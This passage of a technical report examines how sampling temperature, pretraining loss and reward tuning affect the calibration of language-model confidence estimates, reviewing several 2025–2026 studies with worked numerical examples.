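The results at T = 0.5 seem to conflict with the fitted temperatures. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy at a temperature of 1.8 is overconfident at 1 and should be more so at 0.5. Yet on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, every model has a much smaller calibration error at T = 0.5 than at T = 1. The wording effects described earlier could cause this reversal on some questions, but they are unlikely to cause it for every model on both datasets, because the worked examples encourage short answers with few possible wordings.

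The Ministral results on TriviaQA allow a more direct check. For five of the seven measures the fitted temperature is 1.00, so the fitted results should match those at T = 1. But for four of the five, the fitted calibration errors are within 0.001 of those labelled T = 0.5. Swapped labels for T = 1 and T = 0.5 would explain both oddities, though Lamb and colleagues don't comment on the pattern and there may be another explanation.

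If the results for the two fixed temperatures were swapped, Qwen's fitted temperature would still have a higher AUROC than either, but its gain over the raw distribution (T = 1) would be much smaller. On TriviaQA, AUROC would rise from 0.834 to 0.853, rather than from 0.766. Qwen's calibration error on Natural Questions at T = 1 would be 0.319, not 0.487. The ranking of T = 0.5 and T = 1 would also reverse, so these results are weak evidence for preferring 0.5. They are also a poor test of Farquhar and colleagues' convention, which combined temperature 1 with cut-offs.

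### When ranking and calibration disagree

On SQuAD, the calibration errors are already about 0.05 at T = 1, and Lamb and colleagues call the models well calibrated there. But the models answer about 95% of SQuAD questions correctly, so a model that was completely certain of every answer would also have a calibration error of about 0.05, with an AUROC of 0.5. Qwen's AUROC at T = 1 is only slightly higher, at 0.569, so its low calibration error is weak evidence that it can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

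Fitting raised that AUROC to 0.780, but the calibration error also rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.058. For Ministral, the error on SQuAD rose from 0.060 to 0.104. Llama's Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, also got worse, from 0.051 to 0.067. The researchers used the Brier score to select the temperature, but they compared only fitted versions with one another, so the selected temperature could be worse than no fitting.

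The reverse happened in some cases on Natural Questions. With the Gibbs measure, the fitted temperature reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.135 at T = 0.5 to 0.036, but the AUROC of the confidence score fell from 0.739 to 0.709. With counts, Ministral's error fell from 0.087 to 0.055 and its AUROC from 0.748 to 0.728. In these cases, the unfitted setting is better for flagging doubtful answers, and the fitted one is better for stating confidence as a percentage.

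The effect of fitting the temperature also depends on which answer is marked as right or wrong. Kuhn and colleagues mark a separate answer from greedy decoding. Lamb and colleagues mark an answer from the largest cluster, arguing that confidence should come from the same distribution as the answer. For Qwen on Natural Questions, with summed length-normalised likelihoods, fitting raised the AUROC of entropy from 0.752 at T = 0.5 to 0.795 when they marked the largest cluster, but lowered it from 0.745 to 0.737 when they marked the greedy answer. A higher AUROC under one scheme doesn't show that entropy ranks the same answers better, because the two schemes have different sets of right and wrong answers.

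The marking is also generous, because Lamb and colleagues took up to four random answers from the largest cluster and counted the question as correct if any matched the reference. This raises measured accuracy, so an overconfident model looks less overconfident than if they had checked only one answer. In a test on TriviaQA, their text-matching rules agreed with an entailment classifier on 91% of answers. If the rules erred in the same direction on most of the other 9%, measured accuracy could shift by more than the roughly 5% calibration error that remained after fitting.

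More flexible corrections did no better overall. Lamb and colleagues tried Platt scaling, which rescales and shifts the logit of each vocabulary token separately, and adaptive temperature scaling, in which a small network predicts a different temperature for every position. On SQuAD, with Qwen's counts, these reached AUROCs of 0.665 and 0.579, against 0.780 for the single temperature. The network often reached nearly zero loss in training, and they suspect that it fitted punctuation and other filler tokens, which are common and don't indicate which answer is right. A single temperature can't specialise in this way, but it also can't correct one question more than another, which limits how much it can improve the ranking.

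For Llama on Natural Questions, increasing the number of sampled answers from 5 to 25 hardly changed AUROC. Calibration error fell until about ten answers, then levelled off. This fits the upward bias in the largest cluster's share, which shrinks as the sample grows. A temperature selected with ten answers therefore partly corrects for the bias that comes from using only ten.

### Several temperatures in one set of answers

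Fitting needs questions with known answers, and the fitted value doesn't transfer well. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) found that the fixed temperature with the highest AUROC also varied by model and dataset. For semantic entropy on TriviaQA, it was 0.6 for the base model Falcon-40B and 1.0 for the smaller, post-trained Falcon-7B-Instruct. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, it was 0.3 for Falcon-40B.

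Their alternative is to draw a separate random temperature from a range for each answer to a question. They generated five answers per question and drew the temperatures without replacement from five equally spaced values, 0.1 to 1.0. Every question therefore received each value exactly once, in random order, so the method as tested is a fixed mixture of temperatures.

Counting answers from this mixture estimates the average of the cluster probabilities at the five temperatures. In the Australian example, with whole-answer temperature, Canberra's probability rises from 0 at T = 0.1 through 0.06, 0.28 and 0.45 to 0.54 at T = 1. The average is 0.26, about what a fixed temperature of 0.53 would give. The answer at T = 0.1 is nearly always the model's favourite, and the answers at higher temperatures show how easily the model moves away from it. Mixing temperatures may therefore help to rank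 questions, but it gives no better reason to call 0.26 the model's probability for Canberra.

Cecere and colleagues tested Falcon-40B, Falcon-7B-Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SVAMP and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They used 1,000 questions from each set except SVAMP, which has fewer. They measured accuracy on a separate answer generated at T = 0.1, so changing the sampling temperature affected the uncertainty score but not the accuracy.

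The mixture was compared with three fixed temperatures: the best one for each model and question set, chosen with hindsight on the test questions; the one that worked best on average for other models and other question sets; and one chosen at random. Across all the uncertainty measures tested, the mixture's AUROC was on average 3.77% below that of the hindsight choice. The temperature that worked best elsewhere was 5.34% below the hindsight choice, and the random one was 5.85% below.

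Most of the mixture's advantage comes from one model. Averaging the published AUROC values for semantic entropy, which exclude Llama because its interface returned no likelihoods, gives:

| | Best with hindsight | Mixture | Best elsewhere | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models | 0.764 | 0.740 | 0.724 | 0.711 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.773 | 0.759 | 0.714 | 0.721 |
| The two instruct models | 0.760 | 0.730 | 0.729 | 0.706 |

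For the instruct models, the mixture did no better than a fixed temperature that had worked well elsewhere. Its lead comes entirely from Falcon-40B, the only base model in the study, probably because the temperature that suited the post-trained models was too high for it. The mixture protects against a badly chosen temperature, which is useful when an analyst has no labelled questions to choose one with, but it offers little to someone who already has a reasonable setting for similar models.

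Cecere and colleagues describe the mixture as statistically on a par with the temperature chosen in hindsight, because they found no significant difference at the 95% level. But a test on 1,000 questions could miss a real difference. For semantic entropy, the hindsight temperature scored higher in ten of the twelve pairings, and for Mistral on TriviaQA it scored 0.824 against the mixture's 0.754. The real gap is smaller than that, because choosing the best temperature on the test questions somewhat exaggerates its performance.

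Cecere and colleagues also tested temperatures only up to 1.0, which limits their results. The temperatures that Lamb and colleagues fitted were 1.0 or higher. The two sets needn't agree, because Lamb and colleagues chose theirs by Brier score and Cecere and colleagues by AUROC. Still, for Falcon-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the best fixed temperature was the highest one tested, so a higher one might have done better.

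### Rewording the question instead

A higher temperature makes a model's answers vary more, and so does rewording the question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the two on GPT-3.5, sampling six answers to each of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. They varied the fixed temperature, drew temperatures at random between 0 and 1, added irrelevant tokens, changed the system instructions or paraphrased the question.

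Changes in temperature that improved AUROC also lowered accuracy. Among the changes that preserved meaning, paraphrasing improved AUROC the most, and it did not lower accuracy. The experiment uses AUROC as its measure of calibration, but in this report's terms AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether either method brings confidence closer to accuracy.

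If a system samples the user's answer at the same temperature it uses to measure uncertainty, raising that temperature also makes the answer less accurate. In the invented test above, accuracy fell from 0.75 at T = 1 to 0.69 at T = 2. Cecere and colleagues avoided this by generating the marked answer at T = 0.1 and the others at higher temperatures. However, the confidence score may then belong to a different answer from the one the user sees. In the Australian example, greedy decoding can return "Sydney", while the largest cluster at T = 1 is Canberra, with a probability of 0.54. The confidence reported for "Sydney" should be 0.40, its own probability in that distribution, not 0.54.

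According to Cox and colleagues, paraphrasing has an advantage because temperature only reshapes one distribution, whereas a new phrasing can reveal another. In the earlier yes-or-no example, "yes" had probability 0.99 in one phrasing and 0.40 in the other, which average to 0.695. A more stable question, with 0.99 in both phrasings, would look identical at every temperature if only the first phrasing were used, but averaging over both phrasings would distinguish the two questions. Raising the temperature to about 5.6 in the first phrasing would also lower "yes" to 0.695 for the unstable question, but it would do the same for the stable one.

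In an experiment with semantic entropy, one answer to each of six phrasings gave an AUROC of 0.803 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.756 for six answers to a single phrasing. On Natural Questions the values were 0.620 and 0.602, a gap of about two standard deviations across five runs. With twelve answers per question on TriviaQA, four phrasings with three answers each gave 0.831, and one phrasing with twelve answers gave 0.801. Drawing an answer from a new phrasing thus helped more than drawing another from the same one. The method needs a model to write the paraphrases and depends on them keeping the question's meaning.

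The gain also varied with training. Cox and colleagues repeated the test on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, sampling twelve answers at a temperature of 0.6. They scored uncertainty by how far apart the answers lay in a numerical representation of their meanings. For the chat model, using six phrasings instead of one raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions. The base model started higher, at 0.875 and 0.778, and gained less than 0.01 on either dataset.

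They also measured how much of the variation in answers came from the phrasing of the question. With two phrasings and six answers to each, they estimated that sampling noise alone would produce a share of about 17%. The measured shares were 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 25.5% and 32.1% on Natural Questions. Both models' answers therefore depend on a question's wording as well as its meaning, and the chat model's depend on wording more. Changing the temperature on a single phrasing cannot show how large this effect is.

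## What training makes of temperature 1

In those experiments, temperature 1 was one candidate among several, and it often did not score best. The reason to treat it differently comes from how developers train a model. They first train it only to predict text, which produces a base model. They then tune it to follow instructions and earn rewards, which produces a post-trained model like those behind chat assistants. Temperature 1 has a definite meaning for a base model, and post-training changes that meaning.

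### What the loss scores

During pretraining, the software feeds the model a passage and reads off the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log loss. The probabilities come from the plain softmax, with no temperature and no cut-off, so the loss scores the raw distribution. If P is the distribution of the training text and Q is the model's distribution, the average loss is

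$$-\sum_s P(s)\log Q(s)=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The first term is the entropy of the text, which training can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. Minimising log loss is therefore equivalent to minimising this divergence, as Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*.

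Suppose that 100 training passages answer the question about Australia's capital with a single token: 54 with Canberra, 40 with Sydney and 6 with Melbourne. A model that gives the answers exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.868 nats. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.64, 0.35 and 0.01, and the loss on the same passages rises to 0.949. At T = 2 the loss is 0.912. Any temperature other than 1 raises the loss on these passages.

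Even though no real model reaches the minimum loss, training tends to make temperature 1 close to the best temperature for predicting the training text. If dividing every logit by 1.1 lowered the average loss, a small change in the weights of the model's last layer would do the same, and training would tend to find it. This applies only to the average over all the training text, so another temperature may still predict better on a particular kind of question.

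P is a distribution over text, so it reflects how people answer a question in writing, whether or not they are right. If 40 of the 100 passages answer Sydney, the best possible predictor gives Sydney a probability of 0.40, and more training on the same passages won't lower it. The same question can appear in an answer key and in a schoolchild's homework, with different error rates, and a good predictor's probabilities depend on which one the prompt resembles. Worked examples with correct answers, which most of these experiments put before the question, probably make the prompt look more like an answer key.

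Verine and colleagues analyse how temperature affects a model that fits the true distribution imperfectly. In their toy case, 20 of 100 tokens are acceptable at each step. At one position, the model favours some acceptable tokens over others that should be equally likely. At another, it gives 15% of its probability to the 80 unacceptable tokens. Raising the temperature reduces the first error but enlarges the second. The probability of choosing an unacceptable token at that second position rises to 46% at T = 2 and falls to 0.8% at T = 0.5. As T rises, the model's coverage of the true distribution can improve at first, but it declines past a certain temperature. They conclude that raising the temperature often fails to recover variety that the model didn't learn in training.

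### Why the number is 1

The number 1 is a convention. If you halve every logit in a model and sample at T = 0.5, you get the original model's probabilities at T = 1, because (z/2)/0.5 = z. At T = 1, the halved model gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.46, 0.39 and 0.15, the same as the original model at T = 2. The scale that matters is the one used to compute the training loss from the logits, and developers label that scale 1.

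Some training methods put a temperature inside the loss. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) divide the logits by the sampling temperature before computing one of their losses. If a developer trained a model this way with a temperature of 2, the loss would score the model's distribution at T = 2, and sampling at T = 1 would give a sharper distribution.

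The loss also determines which distribution a model learns. GOLD, a method that Pang and He proposed in 2021, multiplies each token's log loss by the square root of the model's own probability for that token. Verine and colleagues show that it favours quality over coverage. Setting the gradient to zero while treating this weight as a constant, as the method does, gives

$$Q(v)\propto P(v)\,Q(v)^{1/2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(v)\propto P(v)^2$$

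A model trained perfectly with GOLD would be too sharp at T = 1, and sampling it at a token-level temperature of 2 would recover the distribution of the training text. Temperature 1 recovers that distribution only when the developer trained the model with log loss on unscaled logits.

### From tokens to meanings

Log loss scores strings, and nothing in pretraining groups them by meaning. Even so, Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model's cluster probabilities at T = 1 should often be calibrated. The argument begins with a property of the loss. The probability of an answer is the probability of its meaning times the probability of its wording given that meaning, so the loss on the answer is a sum of two losses:

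$$-\log p(s)=-\log P_k-\log q(s\mid k)$$

Here k is the meaning of the string s, P_k is the probability of that meaning's cluster, and q is the distribution over wordings within the cluster. Correcting a cluster probability can lower the first loss without changing the second.

Suppose that on the questions where a model gives its largest cluster a probability of 0.70, that cluster is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string in the cluster by 0.643 and rescaling lowers the cluster's probability to 0.60, keeps its wordings in the same proportions, and reduces the average loss on these questions by 0.023 nats. The overconfidence therefore made the model slightly worse at predicting text. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the largest cluster's probability is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment, with a multiplier that depends only on that probability,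 can lower the loss.

The proof doesn't show that training finds these adjustments. For that they rely on an assumption: pretraining leaves no improvement that the model could easily learn. The adjustment must also be possible one token at a time. To lower the probability of a meaning by a factor m, the model has to multiply each candidate token's probability by

$$1+(m-1)\,g$$

and rescale, where g is the probability that the answer will end up with that meaning if the model chooses this token. In the earlier example where Canberra and Melbourne answers share an opening, that opening leads to Canberra 90% of the time. With m = 0.643, its multiplier is 0.68, while the opening that leads only to Sydney keeps a multiplier of 1. The calculation is simple for a model that can compute g, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small additional circuit can then produce the adjusted probabilities.

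Calibration therefore depends on whether the model can predict, before writing the first token, how its answers will divide between meanings. It doesn't need to identify the right answer. A base model can plausibly make this prediction for the capital of France, but probably not for a problem that takes a page of working to answer.

The argument applies only to the probability of the largest cluster. If Canberra has probability 0.54 and Sydney 0.40, the argument gives a reason to expect 0.54 to be calibrated across similar questions, but no reason to expect the same of 0.40. Calibrating every cluster at once would require far more adjustments than a model could easily learn.

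It also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues say that models could well be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The most common answer in text is often false there, so a model that predicts text perfectly would often give high probability to a false answer.

This reasoning applies only to T = 1, because the training loss was computed on the T = 1 distribution. Suppose a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the first is right 70% of the time on questions like this. The first answer's probability would be 0.84 at T = 0.5 and 0.60 at T = 2, neither of which matches its accuracy.

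Training for too long can make a model's probabilities inaccurate even at T = 1. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of image classifiers often keep training after the loss on new images has begun to rise, because the classifiers are still making fewer errors. This can make the classifiers severely overconfident. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and usually stop before it rises.

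### Testing base and post-trained models

To test their predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. As before, they measured a model's confidence as the share of 50 answers sampled at T = 1 that fell in the largest cluster. The models answered with a short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought).

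| | Short phrase or sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Well calibrated in nearly every run | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models were about equally well calibrated whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence. This is evidence that grouping answers by meaning accounts for differences in wording at T = 1, as the theory predicts. Many base models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

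A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B separates the effect of the loss from that of post-training in general. The first version is the base model. Developers fine-tuned the second on example answers with log loss, then trained it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to produce the third. DPO raises the probability of answers that raters preferred relative to answers they rejected. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the first two were better calibrated. Fine-tuning with log loss still scores the raw distribution against text, but DPO doesn't. The result supports the explanation based on the loss, though it comes from a single family of models.

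With a chain of thought, base models were instead underconfident. On GSM8K the largest cluster was almost always right, but its probability was well below 1. For example, 60% of a model's attempts at each problem might reach the right answer while the rest reach various wrong ones. The largest cluster would then be right nearly every time, with a confidence of only 0.60. The model can't easily correct this, because when it starts reasoning it can't predict which final answer it will reach most often.

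A temperature below 1 would probably reduce this underconfidence, since sharpening favours the most common answer when the errors are scattered across many different answers. But it would make the same base model overconfident when it answers in a phrase, because it was already well calibrated there at T = 1. The best-calibrated temperature can therefore depend on whether the prompt asks for reasoning, even for one base model on one set of questions.

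Nakkiran and colleagues also tested directly whether calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models in each of the three answer styles, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's own final GSM8K answer, right or wrong, immediately from the question. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on matched its answers closely, and poorly calibrated where it didn't. Most of the poor matches came from chains of thought, so the fifteen results largely repeat the difference between answer styles. The smallest model adds some support, since it was both hard to predict and badly calibrated when answering in sentences.

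### What reward tuning does

Reinforcement tuning replaces the prediction of text with a different objective. The developer gives each answer a reward, which may come from a rating model or from checking the answer, and trains the model to earn more of it. A penalty usually keeps the tuned model close to the original one. With p for the original distribution, q for the tuned one, r for the reward and λ for the strength of the penalty, the objective is

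$$\sum_s q(s)\,r(s)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Tomihari and Sato restate the known solution:

$$q^*(s)=\frac{p(s)\,e^{r(s)/\lambda}}{\sum_{s'}p(s')\,e^{r(s')/\lambda}}$$

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, and the results are rescaled. The adjustment that corrects an overconfident cluster works the same way, but its factor depends on how often the cluster is right.

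Suppose answers meaning Canberra earn a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and λ = 0.5. Training to the optimum multiplies the weight of every Canberra string by e², or 7.39. The cluster's weight becomes 0.54 × 7.39 = 3.99, while Sydney and Melbourne stay at 0.40 and 0.06. Dividing by the total gives tuned probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The penalty stops the model from becoming certain. The objective is 0.54 for the original model, 0.69 for a model that always answers Canberra, and 0.75 at the optimum.

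A different penalty gives different probabilities from the same rewards:

| λ | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The developer chooses λ to balance reward against drift from the original model, not to make the probabilities match how often the answers are right. The probability of Canberra at T = 1 can therefore be 0.66 or 0.98 depending on λ, even though the facts about Australia and the raters' opinions are the same.

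The reward can also be wrong. If raters believed that Sydney was the capital, the same procedure with λ = 0.5 would give Sydney 0.83 and Canberra 0.15. Rewarding style alone can also change a meaning's probability. If raters rewarded one of the six Canberra wordings for its politeness and gave every other string zero reward, Canberra would rise from 0.54 to 0.71.

These figures describe the exact optimum, which real training only approaches because tuning takes a limited number of steps and the model has to generalise from the tuning questions to new ones. Still, the formula explains why post-trained models are often overconfident at T = 1. Tuning adds probability to the answers that earn rewards, and the objective has no term that compares the resulting probability with accuracy.

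### When a temperature can undo the tuning

The log odds of one answer over another are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Temperature multiplies all log odds by the same number, α, while tuning with a reward adds the difference between the two answers' rewards, divided by λ.

If each city in the example is one token, tuning raises the log odds of Canberra over Sydney from 0.30 to 2.30 but leaves the log odds of Sydney over Melbourne at 1.90, because training rewarded neither Sydney nor Melbourne. No single exponent gives both pairs their original log odds, since the first pair requires α = 0.13, or a temperature of about 7.7, and the second requires α = 1. At T = 7.7, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne would have probabilities of 0.43, 0.32 and 0.25, and Melbourne's would be four times what it was before tuning.

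If Canberra has six wordings and the exponent applies to whole answers, no temperature restores the original value of 0.54. Canberra's tuned probability of 0.90 gives each wording 0.15, which is more than Sydney's 0.09. Raising T towards infinity lowers Canberra's share towards 0.75, where all eight strings are equally probable, and lowering T towards zero raises it towards 1.

Differences between questions cause the same difficulty. Suppose two questions each have two possible one-token answers, and tuning with λ = 0.5 gives the leading answer a reward of 1. Before tuning, the leading answer had probability 0.99 on the easy question and 0.54 on the hard one. Undoing the tuning takes T = 1.4 on the easy question and T = 13.5 on the hard one. A single fitted temperature, like the one Lamb and colleagues chose for each model and question set, is a compromise between such values.

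There is one special case in which tuning is equivalent to a temperature. Tomihari and Sato set the reward of each answer to the logarithm of its own probability under the original model. The factor e^(r/λ) is then p^(1/λ), and the optimum becomes

$$q^*(s)\propto p(s)^{1+1/\lambda}$$

This is whole-answer sharpening, so a whole-answer temperature of 1 + 1/λ reverses it exactly. With λ = 0.5 the exponent is 3, which lowers Canberra's probability to 0.06 in the eight-string example. A whole-answer temperature of 3 restores it to 0.54. A token-level temperature of 3 generally wouldn't restore it, for the reasons given earlier.

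Tomihari and Sato show that rewarding a model for its own confidence can raise or lower the true reward, depending on how that reward covaries with the model's log-probabilities. In the Australian example, each right answer is less probable than the wrong answer "Sydney", so the covariance between correctness and log-probability is −0.31 at T = 1. A small increase in the exponent therefore lowers the probability of Canberra by about 0.31 times that increase.

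It is unclear how closely real reward tuning resembles this special case. Tomihari and Sato cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement-tuned models often do no better than the models they started from when both get many attempts at a problem. This would fit a process that mostly concentrates probability on answers the model could already produce. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that longer reinforcement training can improve a model's results even when it gets many attempts, which sharpening alone wouldn't explain.

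Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that a model tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback was miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 for every test largely corrected this. Multiple-choice answers suit this method because each is a single token, so there are no competing wordings, and token-level and whole-answer temperature are the same. A temperature of 2.5 would exactly reverse self-reward tuning with λ = 2/3. Applied instead to the tuned capitals, with one token for each city, it gives 0.63, 0.25 and 0.12. Canberra's 0.63 is closer to its original 0.54 than the tuned 0.90 was, but the other two cities are still far from their original 0.40 and 0.06.

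The result is about models from 2022 and their average calibration over many questions. It doesn't show that raising the temperature restores a base model's distribution over meanings in open-ended answers.

### Fine-tuning against a temperature sweep

Baldelli and colleagues compared temperature with further training on a task where the right probabilities are known exactly. They asked twelve post-trained models of roughly 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to produce one random number from a stated distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a given mean. They use "calibration" to mean that a model's outputs match the requested distribution, not that the model is right as often as its confidence implies. The results therefore concern how far temperature can reshape probabilities in general.

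Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned each model in two ways. The first trained the model directly on the correct next-token probabilities at each step. The second trained it with ordinary log loss on numbers drawn from the requested distribution, which should bring the model's T = 1 distribution close to the requested one for the same reason that pretraining brings it close to the distribution of text. Both methods used 24 families of distributions. The researchers then tested the models on 36 prompts from 12 other families, with 1,000 samples per prompt.

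As an alternative, they left the models unchanged and sampled them at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. They measured the share of valid numbers and the distance between the sampled and requested distributions, as a fraction of the requested distribution's width. The distances for three of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Unchanged, T = 1 | Unchanged, best temperature for each prompt | Fine-tuned on probabilities, T = 1 | Fine-tuned on samples, T = 1 |
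|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.133 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.241 | 0.172 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.313 | 0.182 | 0.237 | 0.209 |

The best temperature for each prompt was chosen after seeing the results, which a real user couldn't do, and without considering how many outputs were valid. The chosen temperature was often T = 3, where no model produced more than 30% valid numbers. Even with these advantages, ten of the twelve unchanged models were further from the requested distributions than both of their fine-tuned versions. The exceptions were the two smallest models. The unchanged Qwen3-0.6B was closer than both of its fine-tuned versions, and the unchanged Gemma-3-1B was closer than one but not the other. At most 9.5% of the unchanged Qwen3-0.6B's outputs were valid at any temperature, so its result is based on few samples.

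Baldelli and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that temperature preserves the ranking of tokens, as noted earlier. Fine-tuning can change that ranking.

The training also affected requests that didn't specify a distribution, such as asking for a random city. For Qwen3-14B, covering 90% of the probability took an average of 3.5 first tokens before the training, 536 after training on probabilities, and 194 after training on samples. The temperature was 1 each time, so the cluster probabilities for such requests depended heavily on the model's most recent training.

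The fine-tuning that produced this improvement made some models worse at math problems. On a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 62% before fine-tuning and 2% or 3% after, while Qwen3-14B solved 86% before and 88% to 90% after. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers, with no reasoning before them, may have shortened the models' answers on tasks that need reasoning.

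## Reasoning models and hosted models

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before they answer. The definition of a cluster probability stays the same, but the sum now runs over chains as well as wordings. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write the probability of an answer a to a question x as

$$m(a\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,z)$$

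Here z is a chain of reasoning, p(z | x) is the probability that the model writes it, and p(a | x, z) is the probability of the answer given that chain. Summing m over all wordings with the same meaning gives the cluster probability.

### One chain or all of them

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia can reason in only two ways (the figures here are invented). With probability 0.6, it reasons that Australia built a new city as a compromise, then answers "Canberra" with probability 0.98 and "Sydney" with 0.02. With probability 0.4, it reasons from the best-known city, then answers "Sydney" with probability 0.97 and "Canberra" with 0.03. The overall probability of "Canberra" is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.60.

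In a single sampled reply, the answer token will usually have a probability of 0.98 or 0.97. These values are far from the answers' overall probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 because they are conditional on the chain of thought that the model happened to write. The uncertainty is in which chain the model writes, and that is settled before it reaches the answer token.

Temperature therefore acts mostly on the reasoning. The table applies it to different parts of the reply, treating the choice of chain as a single token:

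| Temperature applied to | Canberra at T = 0.5 | Canberra at T = 1 | Canberra at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| The reasoning only | 0.688 | 0.600 | 0.553 |
| Both | 0.692 | 0.600 | 0.549 |

Real models show the same concentration. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) reports that models typically give the tokens they select probabilities above 0.99. Its method estimates an answer's probability by summing over alternative chains, but it changes only one token of the sampled chain at a time and leaves out alternatives with a probability below 0.01. It therefore covers chains close to the sampled one, but in the example it would probably never reach the other line of reasoning.

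Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied the effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one example, a model answered 3 inches when the correct measurement was 2 inches. Its probability for the wrong answer rose sharply as its reasoning converged on that number, and ended higher than when it answered without reasoning. They call this implicit answer conditioning. Longer chains of reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length doesn't explain the effect.

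Across four sets of image questions, reasoning usually made the models more accurate but made their answer-token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. This decline was larger for a version of Qwen3-VL 8B trained to reason than for the ordinary version prompted to do so. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a reliable signal. Welch and colleagues drew those answers with each model's recommended decoding settings, so the agreement rates reflect cluster probabilities under those settings, which may differ from those under the raw distribution.

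Counting final answers is the simplest way to estimate the sum over chains. An analyst who can see token probabilities could instead average p(a | x, z) over the sampled chains, but this reduces the error only slightly when the chain nearly determines the answer. With ten chains in the example, the standard error falls from 0.155 to 0.147.

Some estimators of semantic entropy weight each answer by its likelihood. For a reasoning model, the result depends on whether the software computes that likelihood from the answer's tokens alone or from the whole reply, including the reasoning. If it uses the answer's tokens, the weights are nearly equal and the estimate for Canberra is 0.605. If it uses the whole reply, each transcript counts in proportion to the square of its probability, and the probabilities of long transcripts can differ by factors of millions.

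### Sharpening transcripts or answers

Whole-answer temperature has the same problem with reasoning chains as with wordings. Suppose the model reaches Canberra by six different chains with probability 0.1 each and Sydney by one chain with probability 0.4, and each chain fully determines the answer. Whole-answer T = 0.5 squares each transcript's probability and renormalizes, which gives Canberra 0.06/0.22, or 0.27. Squaring the answers' total probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, would instead give Canberra 0.36/0.52, or 0.69.

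Arzhantsev and colleagues argue for the second calculation, which they call marginal sharpening. Nobody can compute the totals directly, but for a whole-number exponent K there is a way round this:

$$m(a\mid x)^K=\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{K}p(a\mid x,z_i)\Big]$$

We can draw K independent chains, multiply the probabilities that the answer has after each one, and average the product over many draws. In the two-chain example with K = 2, both chains are of the Canberra kind 36% of the time, and the product for "Canberra" is 0.960. The chains are of different kinds 48% of the time, which gives 0.029, and both are of the Sydney kind 16% of the time, which gives 0.001. The average is 0.36, the square of 0.60. Pairs of chains that disagree contribute almost nothing to either answer's average.

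Their algorithm generates several chains in parallel and then writes one answer token by token, favouring tokens that are probable after all the chains in a group. To save computation, it ignores how the answer will continue. They tested it on Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It beat whole-answer power sampling on mathematics and programming, and ran up to 38 times faster on problems with long reasoning. On mathematics it came close to an ordinary majority vote but did not match it.

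The formula adds up chains, but it still treats every answer string separately. Two programs that do the same thing but are written differently count as different values of a, so raising m to a power still penalises an answer that can be worded in many ways. Arzhantsev and colleagues present the method as suited to code and proofs, where this penalty matters most. Generating the answer token by token may reduce the penalty when the wordings diverge late, but the target does not remove it.

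### What power sampling did to accuracy

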